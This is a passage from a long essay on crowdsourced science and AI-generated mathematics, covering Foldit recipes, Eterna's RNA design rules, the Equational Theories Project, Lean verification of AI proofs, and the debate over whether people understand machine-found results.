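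AI companies beat Stadlmann's record within days. Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) treats the episode as part of a wider controversy. Su Weijie, a statistician, obtained the OpenAI result using an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he had begun on 15 August and had finished the proof and paper before Stadlmann's result appeared on 31 August. By October, *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) cited at least six papers from that year on the same bound.

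One person outside the field, working with a model, had improved the record ten times as much as Stadlmann, in about two weeks. The comparison with Polymath isn't exact, because Su could build on its published work and on 12 years of later research. But both pushed a known method further, which is work that suited a group, and on this problem AI has taken it over. Su said that 186 was no great breakthrough, and that Zhang's proof mattered far more than the number 70,000,000.

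### Eight teams against a model

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a direct contest between groups of people and a model. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that range from undergraduate level to ones that winners of the field's top prizes find hard. Epoch AI invited about 40 people to MIT, including exceptional undergraduates and people with advanced training. They formed eight teams, each with four and a half hours for 23 problems. The teams could use the internet and write code, but could not use AI.

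The average human team solved 19 per cent of the 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five, or 22 per cent. The eight teams together solved 35 per cent, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it.

The pooled score shows that real attempts can be far from independent. If every problem had been equally hard and the teams' results independent, eight teams with a 19 per cent success rate would together have solved about 81 per cent of the problems. They solved 35 per cent because they mostly succeeded on the same ones. On the 15 problems that no team solved, each team's chance of success was probably close to zero, at least in the time allowed.

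Pooling the teams' answers favoured the people by giving them eight attempts to the model's one, and by assuming that somebody could tell which team's answer was right. But it also corrected an unfairness by filling gaps in the teams' knowledge, since no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. Epoch AI judged that a fair human score on these problems lay between 20 and 30 per cent, but added that people might do much better with more time.

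Repeated runs of a model overlap in the same way. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. Two independent runs would have solved about 11. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark and concludes that much of it was out of reach even with many attempts.

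Better models then solved problems that extra attempts had not. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 in September 2026, compared with 17 per cent for two runs of GPT-5 Pro before the revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which makes the scores slightly hard to compare but can't account for such a large rise. The human teams had faced easier problems, and nobody has tested a crowd on Tier 4.

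### When numbers can replace ability

Sauermann and Franzoni argue that crowds suit work that divides into many small, independent tasks, and that fewer people can usefully join in proving theorems because it needs more coordination. Being able to check the results matters as much as being able to divide the work. Researchers could test the players' models of the monkey virus protease against X-ray data, but thousands of long, unchecked proofs would only give experts more to read. The Equational Theories Project later met both conditions in mathematics, with millions of small questions and computer-checked answers.

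Adding people doesn't always make a crowd more capable, even when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath answers are easy to check, but eight teams got little further than one on most of the problems because none of them could complete a difficult step in the time available. More people can help with such a step only if a newcomer knows something the others don't.

Dividing a problem well also takes ability. Borderlands Science needed biologists and game designers to turn a million gene sequences into puzzles that anyone could play, and Polymath needed Tao to see which parts of Zhang's proof people could improve separately. Once they had divided the problems, many people could contribute without understanding the whole.

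## Can a crowd's skill be written down and run by a machine?

Players have turned parts of their skill into programs. At least one, a Foldit recipe called Blue Fuse, was nearly as good as what scientists were writing at the time, and it used almost the same method as an unpublished algorithm from Baker's laboratory. But a person still had to decide when to run it. In RNA design, researchers learned more from players' stated rules and finished designs than from their individual moves.

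### How recipes spread

From June 2009, Foldit players could write recipes by listing actions from a menu, such as adding a rubber band or running shake or wiggle. From October, they could also write recipes as scripts with loops and conditions. Players could keep a recipe private, share it with a team or publish it for anyone to copy and change.

In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) tracked recipes for three and a half months during CASP9, when 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes a total of 158,682 times. Some recipes disturbed the protein and then minimised its energy again, which can free it from a local minimum. Others rebuilt whole regions of the chain, and one of these, Overnight_Script, took more than three hours to run on average. Some moved along the backbone minimising one short segment at a time, much like "Brianizing".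 Others only prepared the protein for later steps, for example by putting rubber bands between strands.

Players ran only 26 recipes more than 1,000 times. The most popular was Blue Fuse, which 180 players ran 24,273 times, or about 15 per cent of all runs. A player named vertex made it by modifying Acid Tweeker, a recipe Steven Pletsch had written in December 2009. Other players then made their own versions of Blue Fuse, and some of those versions led to further ones. But vertex also ran another recipe 1,281 times without sharing it.

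In interviews, players said they mostly heard about good recipes by word of mouth, and that the author's reputation affected which ones they tried. Popularity is therefore only a rough guide to quality, so Khatib and colleagues also tested the recipes directly.

### Blue Fuse and Fast Relax

Blue Fuse gets around the steep energy penalty for overlapping atoms by switching most of the repulsion between them off for a while:

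1. Reduce the repulsion between atoms to 5 per cent of its normal strength.
2. Repack the side chains with shake. Overlaps now cost little, so the side chains can settle into a tighter arrangement.
3. Restore the full repulsion and run wiggle, which pushes overlapping atoms apart and lowers the energy of the whole model.
4. Repeat with the repulsion reduced to other levels, up to 30 per cent.
5. Keep the model with the lowest energy.

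Squeezing the protein and then letting it expand can move it to a new minimum that wiggle alone would never reach, because wiggle only goes downhill. An earlier recipe, Quake, did this by pulling the protein together with rubber bands, then removing them and letting it relax. Grom wrote Quake in August 2009, when recipes could not yet change the repulsion.

Over the same period, Baker's group was developing Fast Relax. This algorithm starts with the repulsion at 2 per cent of full strength and raises it to 25, 55 and then 100 per cent, repacking and minimising at every step. It usually runs this cycle for 5 to 15 rounds. Blue Fuse is simpler, but both depend on repeatedly weakening and restoring the repulsion.

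The coincidence is a little less surprising because scientists had been softening the repulsion in protein calculations for decades, and Foldit's developers had given players a control for it. But Classic Relax, which Rosetta had used since 2002, raised the repulsion gradually and didn't keep repeating the cycle, and the players worked out for themselves how to improve on it.

Khatib and colleagues ran the algorithms on 6,758 models of 62 proteins and recorded the average energy each algorithm reached after a given amount of computing time.

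| Blue Fuse compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Classic Relax | Blue Fuse reached lower energies in much less time |
| Fast Relax in full Rosetta | Fast Relax was faster and reached lower energies |
| Fast Relax rewritten with Foldit's tools | Blue Fuse was ahead for runs shorter than 200 seconds, Fast Relax for longer ones |

The last comparison is the fairest test of the players' idea, because Foldit's versions of the optimisation tools are simplified to run quickly on a home computer. Players ran Blue Fuse for an average of 122 seconds, well within the range of run times where it was better, so it suited people waiting at a screen. Players could also combine recipes. A Deep Breath, which joined Blue Fuse to two others, reached lower energies than any of the three alone but took longer.

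The benchmark measured energy, not distance from the true structure, and at CASP9 lower-energy structures had sometimes been further from the true one. It therefore shows that players wrote a very good energy minimiser, but not that their algorithm predicts structures accurately.

### Knowing when to run it

Khatib and colleagues found no recipe that produced top models without a person. A recipe that minimises the backbone segment by segment is useless on a stretched-out chain, because the chain still has to fold and will then need minimising again. Most rebuilding recipes worked well only if the player chose which region to rebuild.

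The best players also timed their recipes differently from everyone else. They used the segment-by-segment recipes heavily near the end of a puzzle. Most players ran one popular recipe, tlaloc Contract, at any stage, while the top players saved it for the end.

The recipes were hard to transfer to Rosetta because each one's value depended on the state of the protein when the player started it. A scientist who copied the code would still lack the player's judgement about when to use it. Some players won the later model-repair puzzles without working by hand, but those puzzles started from nearly finished structures, which left less to decide.

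### Forty rules for RNA

Eterna's players wrote rules in ordinary language instead of code. They had proposed 40 by the end of the game's first six targets, and one player, Eli Fisker, wrote 19 of them.

Some rules have an obvious purpose. A player called aldo suggested sliding a sequence past itself, one base at a time, and counting how many pairs form. This would catch hairpin designs that can slip by one place and pair wrongly. Other rules came from patterns players had noticed in the laboratory results. Fisker wanted the G–C pairs around a junction, where several stems meet, to all have the G on the right.

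To build EteRNABot, Lee and colleagues turned each rule into a formula and adjusted the numbers in it to fit the laboratory results. They then used regression to select a small set of rules that predicted the results well. Five survived:

score = 0.36 × composition + 0.22 × A–U pairs + 0.21 × junctions + 0.12 × clean fold + 0.09 × basic test

The composition rule concerns the proportions of the letters and the predicted folding energy. The A–U rule sets how many A–U pairs, which are weaker, a stem of a given length should have. The junction rule is Fisker's. The clean-fold rule favours designs with few predicted mispairings and strong pairs at the ends of stems. The basic test checks the share of A–U pairs, the energy and the melting point. EteRNABot changes letters at random and keeps a change if it raises the design's score or brings the predicted fold closer to the target.

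Fitting the numbers changed some of the advice. The player who proposed the composition rule recommended 22 per cent G, 13 per cent U and 20 per cent C, but the fitted targets are 15, 7 and 19 per cent. A design with exactly the player's proportions would lose about 17 points out of 100 on the fitted rule.

The table shows each method's best laboratory score, averaged over the nine new targets. The control is a version of EteRNABot that used only standard measures already available in the game, such as the share of G–C pairs.

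| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Players | 95.3 |
| EteRNABot, five rules | 91.6 |
| EteRNABot, all 40 rules | 91.0 |
| Control | 88.3 |
| NUPACK | 87.3 |
| RNAInverse | 81.4 |

The five rules closed a little over half the gap between NUPACK and the players. It is less certain that the players' original ideas were responsible, because the control had also been fitted to the laboratory results. EteRNABot's lead over the control was not statistically clear on the first five targets (p = 0.11) or the other four (p = 0.088), but it was clearer in the test of how strongly the designs bound FMN (p = 0.024).

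Anyone can read the five rules, dispute them or apply them by hand, but the rules don't explain much. The rule with the most weight is largely a list of percentages, and Lee and colleagues say that working out why the rules succeed would need further research.

### Learning from moves and from finished designs

Writing rules takes effort, and players may not be aware of everything they do, so researchers also tried to learn directly from the game's records. *EternaBrain* trained neural networks to predict from a half-finished puzzle which position a player would change next, and to which letter.

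The team first trained the networks on 1.8 million moves from 12 popular puzzles, but the networks learned almost nothing. They chose the right letter for 34 per cent of new moves, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and could not solve even the easiest puzzle in Eterna100. This may be because many of the moves were random clicks, or because players used too many different strategies.

The team then used about 30,000 moves by 72 experts who had each solved at least 3,000 puzzles. The networks now predicted the letter 51 per cent of the time and the position 34 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent by guessing. But the test moves came from the same puzzles as the training moves. On different puzzles, the networks did no better than guessing.

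On its own, the system trained on millions of recorded moves designed RNA worse than earlier algorithms. It solved 61 of the Eterna100 puzzles, compared with 54 for the best earlier algorithm, only after the team added six strategies that players had described and programmers had coded by hand. Most of the useful skill seems to have come from these written strategies rather than the recorded moves.

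Shi, Das and Pande (2018), in *SentRNA*, trained networks on players' finished solutions and ignored the moves that led to them. Players had told them that reaching a solution often took a long series of moves, many of which they later undid. A network that copied every move might also learn the ones that were undone, or get caught in a loop.

SentRNA solved 47 of the Eterna100 puzzles with its networks alone and 78 when it could refine their answers by trial and error. A puzzle counted as solved if any of 154 networks, trained on different samples of solutions, solved it. The earlier algorithms had up to 24 hours per puzzle, while each SentRNA network usually needed less than 90 seconds. But 154 attempts of 90 seconds add up to almost four hours, so the difference in time is smaller than it looks.

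The refinement step included some tricks that Eterna teaches to beginners, so Shi and colleagues also ran it with only ordinary pairing moves. SentRNA still solved 72 puzzles, which is good evidence that the networks had learned something useful from the players. The result was less impressive on 63 targets from outside the game, where SentRNA with only pairing moves solved 53, one fewer than ERD, a program that starts from pieces of natural RNA. With the players' tricks, SentRNA solved 57.

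Nobody can read a strategy directly from SentRNA's weights, but people can look for known strategies in its designs. One is "boosting", in which a player puts a G at the start of a four-letter loop to make the neighbouring stem more stable. Of the networks that received information about the opposite end of the loop, 99.7 per cent learned to boost it, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that did not. SentRNA rarely learned tricks that were uncommon in the players' solutions, such as putting a C in an unusual kind of bulge. Checking designs this way only finds strategies that somebody already knows, so a new one could easily go unnoticed.

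### Learning from the experiments

Das's group released EternaFold, a model trained on laboratory measurements of the players' designs. It predicts how a sequence will fold, so it replaces the energy model that players had learned to distrust.

The measurements first showed how inaccurate the existing models were. The group compared several folding programs' predictions with data on 12,711 player-made designs. ViennaRNA, the program built into Eterna, made more accurate predictions when the researchers raised its temperature setting from 37 °C to 60 °C, although the experiments were done at 24 °C. The program had apparently been overestimating how firmly RNA holds together.

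The group trained EternaFold on three kinds of data: 3,439 known RNA structures, reactivity measurements for 2,603 sequences from Eterna's laboratory projects, and binding measurements for 1,295 molecular switches. An algorithm had designed the switches, so not all the training data came from players. On 31 sets of measurements from other work, including human messenger RNA and the coronavirus genome, EternaFold clearly led on 15 and tied for first on the other 16. It was no better than the best earlier program, CONTRAfold 2, at predicting a single correct structure.

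The players had contributed a wide variety of molecules, many built to test a hypothesis, but none of their reasoning went into EternaFold. Its parameters describe how much small features, such as neighbouring pairs, contribute to a fold. A specialist can read them, but players could not find their own strategies there. However, the program can correct a mistake in the energy model that no player had managed to put into words.

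### A strategy that people and a program can share

Choe, Andreasson and colleagues (2025), in *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs*, describe a player strategy that is both readable and easy to automate. They asked Eterna's players to design a single RNA molecule, 85 nucleotides long, that could recognise a pattern of gene activity found in active tuberculosis. The molecule had to respond to pieces of RNA from three genes, A, B and C, and change its signal when

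[A] × [B] / [C]² = 1/16

where the brackets stand for concentrations. The players worked up to this through simpler puzzles with one or two inputs.

Many of them began with "kernel attractors", stretches of the sensor that could bind to an input or to the reporter, a glowing piece of RNA that provides the signal. The drawback was that each stretch had to attract two or more partners with just the right strength. Players then developed "domain matching", which gives each stretch a partner inside the sensor. With a single input A, it can work like this:

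1. One stretch of the sensor matches A, and a second stretch matches the first. A third stretch matches the reporter, and a fourth matches the third.
2. The designer orders the stretches along the chain so that the first pair and the second pair cannot both form at once.
3. Without A, the first pair forms. The third stretch is then free to hold the reporter, and the sensor glows.
4. When A arrives, it binds to the first stretch and breaks up the first pair. The second pair can now form, which pushes the reporter off, and the glow fades.

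The best player design classified 144 test mixtures with a sensitivity of 89.5 per cent and a specificity of 89.6 per cent. The researchers prepared these mixtures from short pieces of RNA, so the result doesn't show how well the sensor would work on a patient's blood.

Choe and colleagues then built the strategy into a program called Nucleologic. It can change a letter within a stretch or move a whole stretch elsewhere, and it uses a search method from game-playing software to choose which designs to develop. It took longer than the players to produce designs. The team used simulations to pick four designs out of several hundred, and the best of the four worked about as well as the top player designs. The players had needed thousands of laboratory tests to get that far, but Nucleologic started with a strategy the players had worked out over several rounds.

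A person can follow domain matching step by step and see why it should work, which is not true of EteRNABot's percentages or SentRNA's weights. Domain matching also doesn't depend on particular sequences, so a designer can use it for another disease by changing the inputs.

### Crowds that write the program

The distinction between player and programmer was never very clear. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* reports that Eterna's organisers let people use any tools, including algorithms, on the switch puzzles. Software may therefore have done part of the work on some of the designs credited to players.

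On Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, the entry is a program. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* describes a 2025 contest in which more than 1,700 teams wrote software to predict the three-dimensional shape of RNA from its sequence. The organisers tested the entries on 43 unreleased structures. Each program had to work on molecules its writers had never seen, without a person choosing the next move, which no Foldit recipe could do.

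The top three programs scored about as well as the winners of CASP16. The best entry searched for templates, which are known structures that resemble part of the target, and built its prediction from them without deep learning. Foldit's players had done something similar by hand when they threaded a protein along the backbone of a related protein.

The crowd contributed mainly by trying many approaches at once, including one that specialists might have thought out of date. The researchers then combined the template search with ideas from other entries into one model, RNAPro. It did better than any individual entry, but this comparison used the same 43 structures and came after the contest had ended, so RNAPro has not been tested blind, as the entries were.

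## Can people understand what humans and AI find together?

People can often understand a discovery made with AI, but usually only after somebody explains it. Computers now check many proofs that nobody has read, so mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. In the autumn of 2026, experts worked through a few of the most important AI proofs within weeks, but they had barely started on hundreds of others.

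### Checking, following and reusing

A discovery is legible if people can check that it is right, follow how its parts fit together and what each one does, and reuse the idea on a different problem. Blue Fuse, the Foldit recipe, met all three conditions. EteRNABot's rules for RNA were easy to check and to apply to new targets, but nobody could fully explain why they worked.

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows that a result can be checked well before people understand it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written as computer code. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of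 his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a strange new code, unlike the ones specialists use, and cited earlier work without explaining why it applied. The claims about one component were so scattered that she asked OpenAI's model Astra to gather them.

These messages were from the first night, and she expected to learn a lot from the proof eventually. But one of the people best prepared to follow the proof could not follow it, even though Lean had already checked it.

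People can also verify a human-written proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean and simplified it. According to Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

A proof can also be easy to follow even if it was very hard to find, so we can't judge from a problem's difficulty whether people will understand the answer. Researchers had spent years looking for a proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about yes-or-no functions, before Hao Huang found one in 2019. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson guessed that finding the proof had been at least hundreds of thousands of times harder than fully understanding it.

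### Twenty-two million small questions

Volunteers and computers worked together from the start of the Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how they settled about 22 million questions in seven months.

The questions concern magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, which use ◇ at most four times, and asked, for each pair, whether every magma that obeys one law must also obey the other.

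Sometimes the answer is yes. Suppose a magma obeys

x ◇ x = y ◇ z

for all x, y and z. Every product then equals x ◇ x, so any two products are equal, and the magma also obeys x ◇ y = z ◇ w.

To show that the answer is no, one counterexample is enough. The commutative law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, and the game of rock, paper, scissors proves it. Let a ◇ b be whichever of the two wins, with a ◇ a = a. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But the brackets matter:

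- (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors
- rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock

The table shows how the project settled its questions. It includes each law's trivial implication of itself.

| Answer | Number | How the project settled them |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8,178,279 | 10,657 direct proofs, mostly from automated provers; the rest followed by logic |
| False | 13,855,357 | Mostly small tables and simple formulas, many of which computers found |
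| False and very hard (part of the row above) | About two dozen | Delicate constructions, each made for one question |

Logic saved so much work because implications chain together. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C without a separate proof. Many of the laws are also equivalent to one another. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 can hold only in a magma with a single element, where every equation is true. Each of these 1,496 therefore implies every other law on the list, and these implications make up about 86 per cent of the true ones.

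People settled almost none of the cases by hand. They chose which approaches to try, ran the automated provers and worked through the remaining cases. The hardest took several months to establish and formalise, and the final proof needed more than 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors.

Lean also changed how the crowd could work. Polymath had needed people to review and combine what participants posted, which would have been impractical with 22 million statements. In this project, contributions had to be written in Lean, so nobody had to trust the strangers who sent them. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura compares the mathematician in such a project to a program manager who designs the structure and lets people around the world fill the holes.

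Nobody will read the whole table of answers, and there is little reason to. It works like a dictionary. The participants learned more from the cases that didn't fit their methods. They developed several new ways to build counterexamples, and found a family of magmas whose finite members always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, although nobody can yet prove it. They also rewrote a computer's proof for human readers. Researchers had known that the law

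x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z)

forces a magma to have only one element, but every known proof had come with a computer's help. One question about finite magmas, together with its mirror image, resisted nearly all of the project's techniques and remained open.

The project was unusually well suited to helping participants understand what they found, because they had to invent new methods whenever the old ones failed. People who read a finished proof produced by a model haven't had that experience.

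### What a computer check covers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because Lean would reject any proof of it. Accidentally leaving out a hard case would be worse, because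 Lean could then accept a correct proof of an easier theorem.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar case from December. OpenAI's papers say that infinitely many spaces have the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The central theorem in Lean concerns only one such space, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

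A statement is normally much shorter than its proof, so reading it takes less work, but some statements are long too. The startup Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills thousands of pages. The definitions needed just to state it take about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. Even running a check can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, or 260,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Xena's writer ran out of memory when checking it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

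These problems have solutions, and Xena saw no reason to think that the OpenAI proofs would fail the remaining tests. But by mid-November, people had not systematically run those tests.

### How long the reading takes

The best-documented reading time is for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how many bits of a long string a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about the string. A quantum computer can sometimes read exponentially fewer bits than a classical one when the string has a hidden pattern, but the conjecture implies that it can't do so for most random strings.

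The argument for this is easier to follow than the proof of the conjecture. The chance that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, and according to the conjecture, if this chance varies enough, at least one bit has a fair influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the most influential one left, and so on until no remaining bit makes much difference. It can then roughly predict the quantum computer's answer, with only moderately more readings than the quantum computer needs.

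PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, reached a complete proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson learned of it several weeks before the announcement on 6 November. Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts had gone over the proof and understood it, and he linked to an exposition by four of them. He had not yet understood it himself and no longer considered himself an expert on his own conjecture.

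The machine found the proof in less than three days, but people probably took weeks to absorb it, even though these readers were very well prepared. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had settled a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. The proof also built on earlier human work, although the four told PSI that it brought the pieces together in a "rather magical way".

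Two experts rewrote another AI proof for human readers. It concerned two problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and a standard method solves it in about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists widely believed that no method could lower either exponent. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, starting from a proof by an internal Anthropic model.

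For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, and each step takes extra work. The result matters because of what people can learn from it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams traced it to one new tool, a quick way to calculate selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The same tool speeds up various other problems, so their version is legible in all three ways.

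The model's version had been much less useful to a reader. It reinvented parts that already existed in the literature, used unnecessary algebra, left out many citations and gave only a randomized algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams fixed these faults and strengthened the result.

Vassilevska Williams also recognised the approach. She and a student had tried it a few years earlier with different starting formulas, then put their notes aside. When she gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, each refuted a closely related set of conjectures in less than half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. She ran each model only once with the notes, but the results suggest that people had already come up with much of the idea. That must have made the proof easier to explain.

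Other mathematicians have recognised their own ideas too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

Not every famous result has found such readers. In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each rule limits three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps, and under the hypothesis, the exponent must always grow in proportion to n. In Anthropic's algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly. The repository page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists human understanding of the result as "some parts".

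Anthropic had AI models compare the printed proof with the Lean version. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that a month later, no human had confirmed either company's proof. Three academics recruited by OpenAI were running the only organised review.

Nobody has counted how many of the 722 manuscripts have had a careful reader. If each of the 372 problems took four experts three weeks, the reading would take about 4,500 person-weeks, or some 90 years of full-time work for one person. The three weeks is a guess, and many results must be easier than the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Still, 90 years is less than three times what it took to proofread the fly's brain, and a whole profession could manage that. But only a few people can read any particular proof, and they can't replace one another the way proofreaders can.

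New results also arrive before people have absorbed the old ones. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) described having colleagues to dinner while they were all still trying to process one major proof, and OpenAI released another before dessert.

### Results first or understanding first?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) argue that understanding is the goal of mathematics and that solving problems is only a way to reach it. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss it, simplify it and eventually turn it into something a student could learn from a textbook. An AI company that treats such problems as a benchmark can produce a solution without any of this. The medallists warn that if nobody develops the ideas afterwards, mathematics will stop being passed from one person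 to the next.

Foldit's players had a similar problem at CASP9, where a better score stopped meaning a better model.

The idea that mathematicians produce understanding is much older than these models. William Thurston made the point in 1994 (quoted in Collas, 2026). Scholze said the same of mathematical research in June 2026, when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians about AI (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

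There is also a good case for relying on machine proofs that people don't fully understand. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. For example, they use the classification of finite simple groups even though no individual can fully understand its proof. On this view, a verified machine proof is one more reliable tool, and mathematicians can decide later which of these tools are worth understanding.

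The 3SUM result supports Nguyen better than his own examples do. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes the blogger's notes from two years earlier on why he believed that nobody could beat n². His only reasons were that many people had tried and failed, and his own opinion. The answers for around 15 to 20 other problems depend on the answer for 3SUM, so one verified proof corrected the field's beliefs about all of them. Researchers could drop the old assumption before they understood what had replaced it.

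But people can do more with a true statement if they also know why it is true. Aaronson added to his post on the October release that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in them once they understood them. The verified-first position therefore depends on someone explaining the results later, and the medallists doubt that this will happen by itself.

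M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the second response. He agrees about understanding but also blames the profession. He argues that universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it is odd to complain when a machine becomes very efficient at producing them.

Timothy Gowers, who proposed the Polymath projects, refused to sign the medallists' declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says he thinks that some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, others solve problems to understand, and neither group is wrong. He agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered that if you take the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on, you soon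 reach a constant. He later found it much easier to learn about polynomials.

A finished proof doesn't show that kind of lesson. In August, OpenAI released ten results with both a Lean certificate and an account of the model's reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems in mathematics*. In the October release, only ten proofs came with their prompts and a summary of what the model had tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model also worked on more than 3,600 problems without reporting a result, and those failed attempts might be instructive too.

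### Lessons from AlphaZero

Researchers have directly tested whether people can learn a machine's ideas, though in chess rather than mathematics. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and her colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human players might not have.

They first compared AlphaZero's internal activity on the moves it preferred with its activity on moves it had considered and rejected. They treated any consistent difference as a possible concept, and kept the ones that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another program, since one that couldn't was unlikely to help a person. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if that version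 became better at choosing moves in new positions.

Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is encouraging because it tests whether the grandmasters could apply what they learned to new positions. They couldn't repeat a memorised move, so they must have learned something more general, unless the second set of positions happened to be easier for them, which is hard to rule out with four people and no control group. Each player also saw only a few dozen positions, so the smallest gain may amount to a single puzzle. The study counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so the players might also have become better at guessing its style.

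The researchers gave no explanations in words. The four players, who were among the best in the world, worked out the ideas from examples, as chess players often do. An average player would probably have learned less. The researchers also filtered out the concepts that were hard to teach, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many.

### Answers in the form of programs

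Another approach is to have the machine search for something people can read in the first place. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for short computer programs. A language model writes variations on a program, a fixed test scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve on.

One of the problems FunSearch worked on resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest group of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study how large such a group can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 3^8 = 6,561 cards, and the largest known group without a set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

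FunSearch returned a program that built the list of 512 cards. The list alone would have taught people very little, but in related work on larger cases, the researchers noticed that the code treated certain groups of features alike. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and FunSearch found better solutions than before.

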